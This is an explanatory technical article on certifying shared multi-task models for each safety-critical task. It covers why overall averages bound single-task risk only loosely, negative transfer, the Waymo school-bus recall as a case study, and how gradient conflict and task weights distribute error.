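# Certifying shared multi-task models on each safety-critical task

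## Shared models, and why an average certifies no single task

A multi-task model is one trained model that does several jobs. A car's camera network may find pedestrians, trace lane markings and read road signs from the same image, and a hospital's network may look for eleven findings in the same scan. Developers build such models partly because one network usually needs less computing than several, and partly because training on one job can improve performance on another. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, attribute this improvement to the common origin of the data. They point out that the same optics and physics underlie the images used for driving a car and for handling objects, even though the two tasks look unrelated.

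The idea of sharing one model across tasks has been traced to Stein's paradox, a statistical result from 1956. Someone who has to estimate three or more unrelated averages from noisy data gets a lower total squared error by using all the samples together than by estimating each average from its own samples. However, the estimate of any one average can get worse. The same can happen in a multi-task model, and the task that gets worse may be the one on which someone's life depends.

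Tests of shared multi-task models often produce one overall figure, but safety requirements usually concern individual tasks. For example, a car must not miss people, and scanner software must not miss a bleed. Simple arithmetic shows that the overall figure can usually establish very little about any single task.

### Three forms of shared model

The most common design in computer vision has a backbone and heads. The backbone is the set of parameters that all the tasks share, and it turns an image into a long list of numbers called the representation. Each task also has its own head, a smaller set of parameters that turns the representation into an answer. Sener and Koltun write this as fₜ(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the backbone and fₜ is the head for task t. Retraining only the pedestrian head leaves the lane output unchanged, but changing the backbone may change every output.

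A robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions, often uses the same parameters to produce the movements for every task, so it has no heads and is in effect all backbone. It receives the camera image plus an extra input that names the task, which might be a code number or a sentence such as "open the drawer".

With a large language model, the prompt sets the task, and nobody draws up a list of tasks beforehand. Summarising a patient's discharge letter and answering a question about a dose are different tasks, because the correct outputs differ and so does the harm from a mistake, but no boundary inside the model separates them. Anyone who wants to certify the model on one of them has to state which prompts belong to that task.

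### An invented driving network

The terms are easiest to fix on an example. Take an invented network with one forward camera, one backbone and three heads, for pedestrians, lanes and signs. Each head does one task. A task is a job with its own inputs in use, its own correct outputs and its own requirement. For the pedestrian task the inputs are street images with a person near the road, the correct output is a box around that person, and the requirement, let us suppose, is that the network misses no more than one person in a thousand. (False alarms on an empty road would need a requirement of their own.)

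A case is one thing that a head has to get right, such as a lane marking, a sign or a person. A single image can contain several cases. Suppose a test drive has a million cases, of which 900,000 are lane markings, 90,000 are signs and 10,000 are pedestrians. These numbers are made up, but the imbalance is plausible, since most images of a road contain a lane marking and few contain a person about to step off the kerb.

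Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. With several tasks there are several losses, and the usual practice, in Sener and Koltun's account, is to minimise their weighted sum:

c₁L₁ + c₂L₂ + c₃L₃

Each L is the average loss of one task over the training examples, and each c is that task's weight. The weights affect which task ends up with the errors.

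The operating distribution is the mix of inputs that a task will meet in use. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch stress that developers only ever have samples from this distribution, which may miss parts of it, and that the distribution changes after the samples are collected. They give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets, so a detector would generally label the rider as a pedestrian.

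Task risk is the expected loss, or the probability of failure, of the model on one task under its operating distribution. Tests can only estimate it. A certificate is either a claim that a task risk is below a stated limit, with stated confidence and assumptions, or a proof of a stated property. For example, "With 95% confidence the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand in daylight, provided that the test images are a random sample of those the cars encounter" would be a certificate for the pedestrian task. "The network is 99.9% accurate" would not be a certificate, because it doesn't specify a task.

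### The averaging argument

Suppose that the invented network does get 99.9% of the million cases right. What follows for pedestrians?

Every case belongs to exactly one task, so each task has a share of the cases, and the shares add up to one: 0.90 for lanes, 0.09 for signs, 0.01 for pedestrians. The overall risk R is then the sum of the three task risks, each multiplied by its share:

R = 0.90 × R(lanes) + 0.09 × R(signs) + 0.01 × R(pedestrians)

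This is plain bookkeeping. Anyone who counts the errors task by task, adds them up and divides by a million gets the same number. The only other premise is that no task risk can be negative. None of the three terms can therefore exceed the whole, which gives 0.01 × R(pedestrians) ≤ R. For any task t with share wₜ the general form is

Rₜ ≤ R / wₜ

An overall error of 0.1%, divided by a share of 1%, leaves room for a pedestrian risk of 10%. No cleverer calculation from the same two numbers can bring that down, because a network that makes all its errors on pedestrians reaches the bound exactly. Three networks with the same overall score show how far apart the possibilities lie:

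| Network | Lane errors (of 900,000) | Sign errors (of 90,000) | Missed pedestrians (of 10,000) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 900 (0.1%) | 90 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) | 0.1% |
| Lopsided | 450 (0.05%) | 90 (0.1%) | 460 (4.6%) | 0.1% |
| Extreme | 0 | 0 | 1,000 (10%) | 0.1% |

For rarer tasks, the bound doesn't limit the task's error at all. A task that makes up one case in a thousand could fail every time without pushing the overall error above 0.1%.

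Evidence is needed before dismissing the extreme network as a mathematical curiosity and assuming that three heads on one backbone will be about equally good in practice. Sener and Koltun reject something close to this assumption when they write that tasks which do not compete are rarely found. Abrecht and colleagues add that a detector may be less accurate on object classes that seldom appear in its data. So the task with the smallest share, for which the bound is loosest, may well also have an above-average error rate.

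The average can still bound the risk on a single task, but only if the overall error is far below that task's limit. To show from the overall figure alone that the pedestrian risk is at most 0.1%, the developer would have to bring the overall error down to 0.001%, or ten errors in a million cases. The developer can avoid this requirement by counting missed pedestrians separately in the same test drive.

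An improving average also does not show that each task has improved. If an update to the even network removes 300 lane errors but adds 200 missed pedestrians, the overall error falls from 0.1% to 0.09% while the pedestrian risk rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

Some published averages weight every task equally, regardless of its frequency. With three tasks, the error rate on any one task can then be up to three times the average. A CT triage device cleared in 2026 has a published mean sensitivity across eleven findings. Without other figures, that mean would show only that the miss rate for any one finding is at most eleven times the average miss rate.

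### Weighting by severity

A safety engineer will object to counting a missed pedestrian and a wobbly lane line as one error each. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two meanings of risk. Standard loss functions in machine learning weight every example equally, whereas safety engineers commonly define risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent, mild one. Developers can account for severity by multiplying the loss on grave cases or by showing the network more of them.

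Giving one task's errors more weight tightens the bound on that task's risk but loosens the bounds on the others. If a missed pedestrian counts 100 times as much as any other error, pedestrians carry about half of the total weight instead of 1%, and a weighted error of 0.1% limits the pedestrian risk to about 0.2%. But the weighted shares must still add up to one, so the other tasks' shares shrink. The share of signs, which include stop signs, falls from 9% to about 4.5%, and the bound on the sign risk loosens from 1.1% to 2.2%. No set of weights avoids this tradeoff. For a model with three tasks, the best limit that one average can place on all of them at once is three times the average, which is what equal shares give.

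A weighted sum also lets gains on one task offset losses on another. If a missed pedestrian is weighted 100 times as heavily as a lane error, a model that misses one more pedestrian but makes 100 fewer lane errors gets the same score. That trade-off may be useful to a developer choosing between two models, but a better lane head does not help a model meet a requirement to miss at most one pedestrian in a thousand.

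Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) show in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* that the severity of a missed object depends on what the car is about to do. In their example, the perception system misses another vehicle twice. The planned path runs into the missed vehicle the first time but not the second, when the error is harmless. They therefore use the motion plan to estimate the probability that the danger in the actual scene exceeds a threshold, given that the danger in the perceived scene stays below it. On 100 simulated perception failures, their estimator's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false alarms, was twice that of the best earlier method.

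This accounts for severity better than a fixed factor per task, but it makes the averaging problem harder to fix with weights, because a factor of 100 for "pedestrian" is itself an average over people on the far pavement and people just in front of the car. Antonante and colleagues built their method to decide, while the car is driving, whether to trigger a safety manoeuvre. That is a good use of a severity estimate, but it is quite different from showing that a task's risk lies below a limit.

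### Training for the worst task

A developer can train on a worst-task objective, which is the highest of the task losses, instead of their weighted sum. Each training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss of whichever task is currently worst. This can produce a different model from the weighted sum, often one with more even results across tasks, which may be desirable in a safety-critical network.

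Minimizing the worst-task loss still certifies nothing, because the lowest value the network can reach may be far too high. For example, the best possible model by this measure may fail on 3% of lanes, 3% of signs and 3% of pedestrians, which is thirty times the failure rate allowed for pedestrians. The losses are also averages over training examples, whereas the task risk is the failure rate on new inputs. They usually measure a smooth substitute for failure, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually.

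Sener and Koltun's alternative to the weighted sum has the same limitation. They look for Pareto optimal solutions, in which no task can improve unless another gets worse. A network that reads every lane and sign correctly but misses one pedestrian in ten can be Pareto optimal if every change that would improve pedestrian detection would also make lane detection worse. Pareto optimality compares a model with others that the same training could have produced, while a safety limit applies regardless of how those other models perform.

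A developer could certify every task by testing each one on fresh data, computing an upper limit for each risk, and publishing the highest limit. But this guarantee would come entirely from the separate tests, so it would hold equally well for a model trained on a plain sum of the task losses.

### Tasks and subgroups

A network can also meet the requirement for a task as a whole while failing it on a small share of that task's cases. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 pedestrian cases show a child, and that the network misses ten people in all, which just meets the requirement of one in a thousand. If all ten are children, the network misses 2% of the children.

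Children are a subgroup within the pedestrian task, not a separate task. A subgroup is a subset of one task's inputs. The correct output for a child, as for any other pedestrian, is a box around the person, and the same head produces it. Lanes and pedestrians have different correct outputs, and in the invented network each has its own head.

A certifier can test every task of a network with heads, because the designers fix the list of tasks. The list of subgroups has no end, because any subgroup can be divided further, from children to children at dusk to children at dusk in yellow raincoats. Abrecht and colleagues argue that it is practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world in which a car drives, so no list of subgroups will be complete. A certificate for the pedestrian task is therefore also a claim about an average, taken over the people the cars meet,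 and it covers each subgroup only through the bound above. If a regulator cares about a particular subgroup, such as children, it can set a separate limit for that subgroup, which then needs its own tests.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes one of the most detailed overall safety records of any system of this kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company calculated these figures itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

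Even within this record, the average covers a wide range of results. The reduction in injury crashes is 96% at intersections, 93% for pedestrians, and 48% for rear-end crashes.

Stopping for a school bus is a task in the sense defined above. The input is a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the correct output is to stop and stay stopped, as state law requires. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed at this task. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm. The agency noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

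On December 10, 2025, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to clear the road. Waymo found the fault in October and updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

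The crash record could not have revealed any of this, because a car that passes a school bus and hits nobody adds no crash to it. The failure is missing from the record, not just diluted. It was not especially rare. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, or one in about 1.5 million. The record also pools the miles of all software releases to date, so even if a fault introduced in one release and removed in another did cause crashes, they would be diluted by years of other driving.

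Waymo says that its crash comparison is not meant to settle whether the system is "safe enough", and that it makes that judgement before each release, in a separate safety case. On the same page, though, it argues that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that human drivers face. This is a reasonable argument about many situations of the sort that lead to crashes when a driver handles them badly, but it does not support a claim about any particular one.

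There is no good public figure for how often the cars fail at this task. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, puts the Austin count at 23 by the end of January, some of them after the recall, and quotes Waymo's chief safety officer on "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Estimating the task risk would require counting incidents and encounters on the same basis. The Austin count is a minimum, because the incidents came to light through cameras on the buses there, and an "encounter" may include a bus that is simply driving along.

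At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

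In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The same month, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had driven into construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

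Neither the recall filing nor the NTSB's preliminary account shows that the school-bus fault came from one task damaging another through shared parameters. A change to prediction did upset the response to buses, but Waymo does not say which parameters the two functions share, if any. A new prediction method can also cause errors in the planning software that receives its output, even when the two share no parameters.

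## Negative transfer: when joint training makes a task worse

Suppose the example driving network misses 2% of pedestrians. Sharing a backbone with lane and sign detection may be the reason, or pedestrians may be hard to detect with that camera and those training images. To find out, the developer can train a second network on pedestrians alone, called the single-task baseline, and test both networks on the same images. If the baseline misses only 1.5%, joint training has made pedestrian detection worse, which is called negative transfer. Transfer is positive if the baseline misses more than the shared network does, say 3%, because joint training has then helped.

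For a task t, the transfer is the difference between two task risks:

Transferₜ = Rₜ(alone) − Rₜ(shared)

Each task has its own transfer value, so the same network can show positive transfer on signs and negative transfer on pedestrians. The formula doesn't specify how to train the baseline network on a task alone, so the developer has to decide how large that network should be, what data it gets, and how much to tune it.

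### The choice of baseline

The size of the single-task networks used for comparison can change whether joint training appears to help or harm a task. Standley, Zamir and colleagues found this in an early computer vision study, *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019). They used about four million images from 3D scans of buildings, and five tasks: labelling each pixel by the kind of object it shows, estimating distance, estimating which way each surface faces, finding keypoints, and finding edges. They trained a network for each of the 31 possible combinations of these tasks. Then they compared the shared networks with single-task networks of the same size, and with smaller ones that together needed only as much computing as the shared network.

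| Tasks in the shared network | Average loss compared with full-size single-task networks | Average loss compared with single-task networks of the same total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

The same four-task network is about 11% worse or 5% better, depending on the comparison. The right-hand column is more relevant to a developer whose car has room for only one network's worth of computing and so cannot run four full-size networks. The middle column shows whether sharing has reduced a task's accuracy.

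These figures are averages over tasks, and the results for single tasks vary far more. When Standley and colleagues trained edge detection together with object labelling in a small network, edge detection did 34.64% worse than when trained alone in a half-size network, while object labelling did 3.07% better. In a larger network, edge detection did 27.80% better with the same partner, but 21.93% worse when they used only 5% of the training images. Across all pairs of tasks, the results for the small network barely correlated with those for the large one. A developer therefore has to measure whether lane detection harms pedestrian detection on the network in question, and can't look it up in a published table.

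Unequal dataset sizes raise a similar problem. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) trains a shared network to predict an alloy's electrical resistivity, its hardness, and whether it can form a glass-like (amorphous) solid. There are 52,388 samples for resistivity but only 800 for hardness and 840 for the amorphous task, and they are mostly different alloys. The shared network learns from all of them, while the hardness baseline learns only from the 800 hardness samples. That comparison is fair for someone who already has the data, but someone deciding what to measure next would want to know how a baseline with more hardness samples would do.

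Tuning effort is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing joint and separate training. Kang scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the measured values that they explain. The hardness score fell from 0.832 when the task was trained alone to 0.724 in a plain shared network and 0.694 in a more elaborate one, and the resistivity score fell from 0.897 to about 0.84 in both. But Kang had multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to make up for the shortage of samples, and reports that this made training unstable. With a weight of 10, the shared network scored 0.761 on hardness and 0.874 on resistivity. In another experiment with the same three tasks, it matched the baseline resistivity score of 0.897.

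The baseline, a network trained on hardness alone, also varied, scoring 0.832 in Kang's main comparison and 0.868 in a later experiment. One remedy for gradient conflict, in which a training step that helps one task hurts another, raised the shared network's hardness score to 0.855. Kang describes this as surpassing single-task performance, but it surpasses only the lower baseline.

Robot policies are also sensitive to the training method. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a policy trained on pooled data from all tasks did worse than the average single-task policy. When the shared policy instead learned to imitate the outputs of the single-task policies, its average success rate rose to 79.5%, above their average. It could still do worse on individual tasks, such as the one on which the single-task policy succeeded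 99% of the time.

Some studies use the term "negative transfer" when comparing one mixture of tasks with another. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write, summarise and translate computer code. Compared with training on all three tasks, leaving out translation improved the summaries of Python code by 19.7% on an automatic text-similarity score, and leaving out code writing made them 24.9% worse. These results help a developer choose which tasks to train alongside summarisation, but they don't show whether any of the mixtures beats training on summarisation alone.

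### Forgetting, underfitting and noise

A model can also get worse at a task when it is later trained on something else, which is called forgetting. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning a language model on one task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, improved performance on that task by 4.0% on average and worsened performance on the others by 5.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, improved performance on the chosen task by 6.8% and on the others by 2.3%. These changes are measured against the same model before fine-tuning, not against models trained on each task alone. A model that forgets when trained on tasks one after another might have learned them all well together.

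Underfitting is harder to separate from negative transfer. A model underfits when it does badly even on its own training examples, for instance because training was too short. *ManiLadder* (2026), a benchmark of 112 robot-manipulation tasks, compares one policy fine-tuned on all the tasks with policies fine-tuned on one task each. Both had 20 demonstrations per task, and the shared policy got 112 times as many training steps as each single-task policy. The shared policy's average success rate was 8.6%, against 33.5% for the single-task policies. On the first of the benchmark's four difficulty levels, the rates were 25.9% and 75.4%.

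That is a very large amount of negative transfer by the definition above. But equal steps per task do not guarantee equal progress. If the shared policy also fails to reproduce its training demonstrations, the developer should try longer training or a larger network before concluding that the tasks are incompatible. Underfitting and incompatibility can overlap, because competition for limited capacity can leave a task underfitted.

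Noise between training runs can look like transfer in either direction. Kang trained every network five times from different random starting points. The hardness score of the plain shared network had a standard deviation of 0.078, nearly nine times that of the baseline, so a single run could easily have scored 0.65 or 0.80. Standley and colleagues left out error bars because their test set was so large, but a large test set only reduces variation from the choice of test images, not variation between training runs. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) reports a total test loss of 0.594 for joint training on five vision tasks and 0.535 for separate training, based on a single run because one joint run took about 146 GPU hours.

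Repeated runs measure a training method's average effect, but a certificate covers one set of trained parameters. If the method's results vary as much between runs as those of Kang's shared network did on hardness, the average transfer is a poor predictor of transfer in the model deployed in the car.

*When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) counts a drop in success as negative transfer only when it is statistically significant, because robot trials are noisy, and finds no significant harm in its main experiments. This criterion reduces false alarms, but in small trials it can miss serious harm. If one policy fails 5 times in 50 attempts and another fails 10 times in 50, the failure rate has doubled, yet Fisher's exact test, which the study uses, gives a p-value of about 0.26, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. For a safety-critical task, a finding of "no significant harm" should come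 with an upper limit on the harm the trial could have missed.

### Tasks with little data

Joint training should help most when a task has few examples of its own. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, cite a bound from learning theory that explains why, and also why it can fail. In words, the bound is:

error on the task ≤ lowest achievable error + sampling term + mismatch term

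The sampling term shrinks as the total number of examples across all tasks grows, so a task with little data can gain a lot from the others. The mismatch term reflects the error that even the best single function would make on the tasks together, and more data doesn't reduce it. A task with plenty of its own data already has a small sampling term, so joint training offers little benefit to offset the mismatch.

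In *MotionTrans* (2025), adding recordings of people doing other tasks barely changed a robot policy's average success on its 15 tasks, which was 58.7% with the recordings and 58.0% without them. One possible explanation in the paper is that the robot already had enough demonstrations. But the policy became better at pouring cola and worse at pressing a computer mouse, which it sometimes touched without pressing.

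Kang's hardness task, which has 800 samples, is a better test of what the bound suggests, because Kang varied the amount of resistivity data. With 1,000 resistivity samples, the shared network scored 0.830 on hardness. The score peaked at 0.866 with 5,000 samples, then fell to 0.845 with 10,000, 0.756 with 25,000 and 0.668 with all 52,388. A moderate amount of resistivity data did not lower the hardness score and may have raised it, depending on which of the two baselines one trusts. The full amount lowered it a lot, even though the hardness examples were the same throughout.

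The amorphous task, which was almost as short of data, seems to have benefited. The more elaborate shared network found 72.2% of the amorphous alloys, against 61.7% for the baseline. But the test set contained only about 46 such alloys, so the gain is about five alloys. The shared network was also wrong more often when it labelled an alloy amorphous, and it was slightly worse at ranking alloys by how likely they were to be amorphous. Part of the gain may therefore come from applying the label more often, which the developer could also achieve with the baseline by lowering the score required for that label.

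In *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025), one policy learned to control a robot hand and a simple gripper. Joint training raised the hand's success at picking up a block for stacking by 25.3 percentage points and the gripper's by 13. On another block task, the hand gained 13 points, but the gripper, which had less camera information there, got worse.

Standley and colleagues tested the low-data argument by cutting their training set to about 200,000 images, and most tasks then did worse with a partner than alone. The average effect was still positive because edge detection improved a lot with certain partners. The result shows that having less data is not enough to make joint training helpful, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for very small tasks, since 200,000 images is still a lot compared with 800 alloys.

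Millinghoffer and colleagues looked at how transfer changes as data accumulate. Their 244 tasks were to predict whether a compound acts on each of 244 proteins. They divided about 50,000 compounds into ten parts, keeping compounds with the same chemical core together so that the test compounds were not near copies of the training ones. They then trained single-task and shared networks on one to nine of these parts, and fitted a curve to each task's results:

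performance = c − e^(b − an)

Here n is the number of training examples, c is the level that performance approaches with unlimited data, and a and b govern how quickly it gets there. If joint training only speeds up learning, a developer can eventually replace it with more data for the task itself, but more data won't close the gap if joint training changes c. Across the 244 tasks, gains from joint training correlated with increases in c (rank correlation about 0.5) but not with changes in a. This suggests a lasting benefit, though c is extrapolated beyond the available data.

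With nine parts of the data used for training, joint training significantly improved 137 of the 244 tasks on one common measure of ranking quality, and 94 on another that gives more weight to finding the active compounds without false alarms. That many improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. But these counts don't separate any tasks that got worse from those that barely changed, and a developer who cares about one protein needs to know which group it is in. Millinghoffer and colleagues also tried the grouping method from *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, and found no grouping that reliably did better than training on all the tasks together.

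### "Safe" multi-task learning

In *Deep Safe Multi-Task Learning*, Yue, Ye and colleagues (2021) propose a network design meant to prevent negative transfer. They call multi-task learning safe when no task does worse on new data than it would if trained alone. This definition doesn't measure harm, so joint training counts as safe for a pedestrian detector that misses 10% of people when trained alone and 9.9% when trained jointly.

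Their network has a public encoder, which is a backbone in the sense used so far, and a private encoder for each task. The private encoder usually has the same structure as the public one and sits beside it, but only one task uses it. For an input x, a gate mixes the two representations:

αₜ × public(x) + (1 − αₜ) × private(x)

The mixture then goes to the task's own decoder, which produces the answer. Training sets αₜ between 0 and 1 for each task. At 1 the task relies entirely on the shared backbone, and at 0 it uses a separate network.

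In the two-stage version, the developer first fixes every gate at 0 and trains the private encoders and decoders, which amounts to training the single-task baselines. The developer then freezes those encoders and decoders and trains the public encoder and the gates. Any task that gains nothing from the public encoder can keep its gate at 0, so after sufficient training no task has a higher training loss than its baseline. Yue and colleagues also train everything at once, but for that version they prove only that the average training loss is no higher than the baselines'.

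A task's training loss can differ from its expected loss on new data, so they add a theorem about the expected loss. It states that, with a chosen probability, the two-stage version's expected loss on a task exceeds the baseline's by at most an allowance that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. One part of this allowance is √(18 ln(2/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted chance of error and losses run from 0 to 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this part alone is about 0.08, or eight percentage points if the loss is a miss rate. Reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 66 million examples. The theorem shows that the design is sound as n grows, but it can't establish that a network with a 1% limit is no worse than the baseline.

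The measured results are more encouraging. On four collections of images, the proposed "safe" networks did at least as well as the baselines on every measure. An ordinary shared backbone did worse than the baselines on at least one measure in each collection. On one collection of indoor scenes, its average change was almost exactly zero because it got better at labelling objects and estimating distance but worse at judging which way surfaces face. However, some of the safe networks' margins are tiny. One is 0.01 points on a score of about 65, and the tables don't report variation between training runs, so a repeat could easily turn that gain into a loss.

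The protection also requires many more parameters. For five tasks, the two-stage network had 91 million, compared with 80 million for five separate networks and about 35 million for the ordinary shared network. A more compact version had 54 million and still matched or beat every baseline, but Yue and colleagues have no proof for it.

### Transfer and the safety limit

Like Pareto optimality, transfer is a comparison with other networks, so it can disagree with a safety limit in both directions.

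Suppose a network may miss at most 1% of pedestrians. A network trained on pedestrians alone misses 4%, and the shared network misses 2%. Joint training has halved the miss rate, so the transfer is positive and Yue and colleagues would call it safe. But the shared network still misses twice as many pedestrians as the limit allows, so it can't be certified. Switching to a separate pedestrian network would double the miss rate. The developer needs better training data, a better detector or a narrower set of driving conditions.

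Now suppose that the network trained alone misses 0.2% and the shared one misses 0.5%. The transfer is negative, because joint training has more than doubled the miss rate. The shared network still meets the limit, with 50 misses in 10,000, and can be certified if the developer has enough evidence for that figure. But its safety margin is smaller. If heavy rain triples both miss rates, the network trained alone misses 0.6% and still passes, while the shared network misses 1.5% and fails.

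Testing the shared network on pedestrians can bound its miss rate directly. A developer could also bound it indirectly, by adding the effect of transfer to the separate network's certified miss rate. If the separate network has a certificate for at most 0.3%, and tests show that sharing adds at most 0.3 percentage points, the shared network misses at most 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but measuring transfer already requires testing the shared network on pedestrians. The indirect method also needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.5% at the usual significance level, the developer would need roughly 6,000 pedestrians for each network, if the two are tested on separate samples.

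Comparing the shared network with a separate one is more useful for deciding what to do about a task. It can show whether a separate network would help when the task fails its limit, and how much margin the developer gives up by sharing when the task passes. A regulator might reasonably ask for the comparison even when the shared network passes, to find out whether spending more on computing would have produced a network that misses fewer people.

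## How conflicting gradients and task weights distribute error

A single-task baseline can show that sharing has made a network worse at finding pedestrians, but not how this happened. Part of the explanation is that each training step moves the backbone in one direction for all the tasks at once, and the task weights help determine that direction.

### One training step

The gradient of a task's loss is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. With a weighted sum of losses, training repeats four operations:

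1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute each task's loss.
2. Compute the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ of the three losses with respect to the backbone's parameters.
3. Multiply each gradient by its task weight and add them up: g = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃.
4. Move the backbone's parameters a small distance against the total: θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

Each head moves according to its own task's gradient. If the step is small, moving the backbone changes the loss of task 1 by about

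−η (c₁ g₁·g₁ + c₂ g₁·g₂ + c₃ g₁·g₃)

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the products of two lists' matching entries. The first term can't be negative, so a task's own gradient always pushes its loss down. But g₁·g₂ is negative when the two gradients point away from each other. In this case, called gradient conflict, a small step against one task's gradient alone lowers that task's loss but raises the other's. A step that combines the gradients may still lower both losses, depending on the gradients' sizes and the weights.

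The smallest example has two tasks and one shared parameter θ. Let the lane loss be θ² and the pedestrian loss (θ − 1)². The lane loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the pedestrian loss at θ = 1. Their gradients are 2θ and 2(θ − 1), which have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose the developer gives lanes a weight of 0.9 and pedestrians 0.1, and training starts at θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the weighted total is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.42. The lane loss falls to 0.18 and the pedestrian loss rises to 0.34. Training continues until the weighted total is zero:

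0.9 × 2θ + 0.1 × 2(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.1

The final losses are 0.01 for lanes and 0.81 for pedestrians. Equal weights would give 0.25 for each. No weights can bring both losses to 0.1 or below, because θ would have to be at most 0.32 for lanes and at least 0.68 for pedestrians.

### The Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no task's loss can be lowered without raising another's. In the example, it consists of the pairs of losses for θ from 0 to 1. The outcome at θ = 1.5, with losses of 2.25 and 0.25, is not on the front because moving to θ = 1 lowers both.

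Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) state in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that any parameters that minimise a weighted sum of the losses, with fixed positive weights, are Pareto optimal. They also state that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, like the two above), every point on the Pareto front minimises the sum for some choice of weights. In the example, a pedestrian weight of w leads to θ = w, so the developer can reach any point on the front by choosing w.

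The outcomes with pedestrian losses of 0.81 and 0.01 are both Pareto optimal. If the safety requirement is a pedestrian loss of at most 0.1, about two thirds of the front fails it. Better optimisation can move a network onto the front, but someone still has to choose which point on it to aim for.

### Gradient projection and multiple-gradient descent

Many proposed optimisers change how task gradients combine. Two of the best known are PCGrad, which projects conflicting gradients, and MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm.

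Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad. For each task i, it starts with the gradient gᵢ and compares it with the other tasks' gradients in random order. Whenever the inner product with gⱼ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / gⱼ·gⱼ) gⱼ

It then adds up the altered gradients and takes a step against the total.

A backbone with two parameters might have a lane gradient of (7, 1) and a pedestrian gradient of (−1, 1). Their inner product is −6, so they conflict. The plain sum is (6, 2), and its inner product with the pedestrian gradient is −4, so an ordinary step would make pedestrian detection worse. PCGrad changes the lane gradient to (4, 4) and the pedestrian gradient to (−0.16, 1.12). Their sum, (3.84, 5.12), has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small enough step lowers both losses.

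MGDA looks for weights instead. Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks as their way of finding Pareto optimal solutions. At every step it chooses weights α that are not negative and add up to one, so as to make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise |α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …|²

If the shortest combination is not zero, a small step against it lowers every task's loss. If it is zero, no direction improves all the tasks to first order, and the algorithm stops. For the two gradients above, MGDA gives lanes a weight of 0.125 and pedestrians 0.875. The combination is (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

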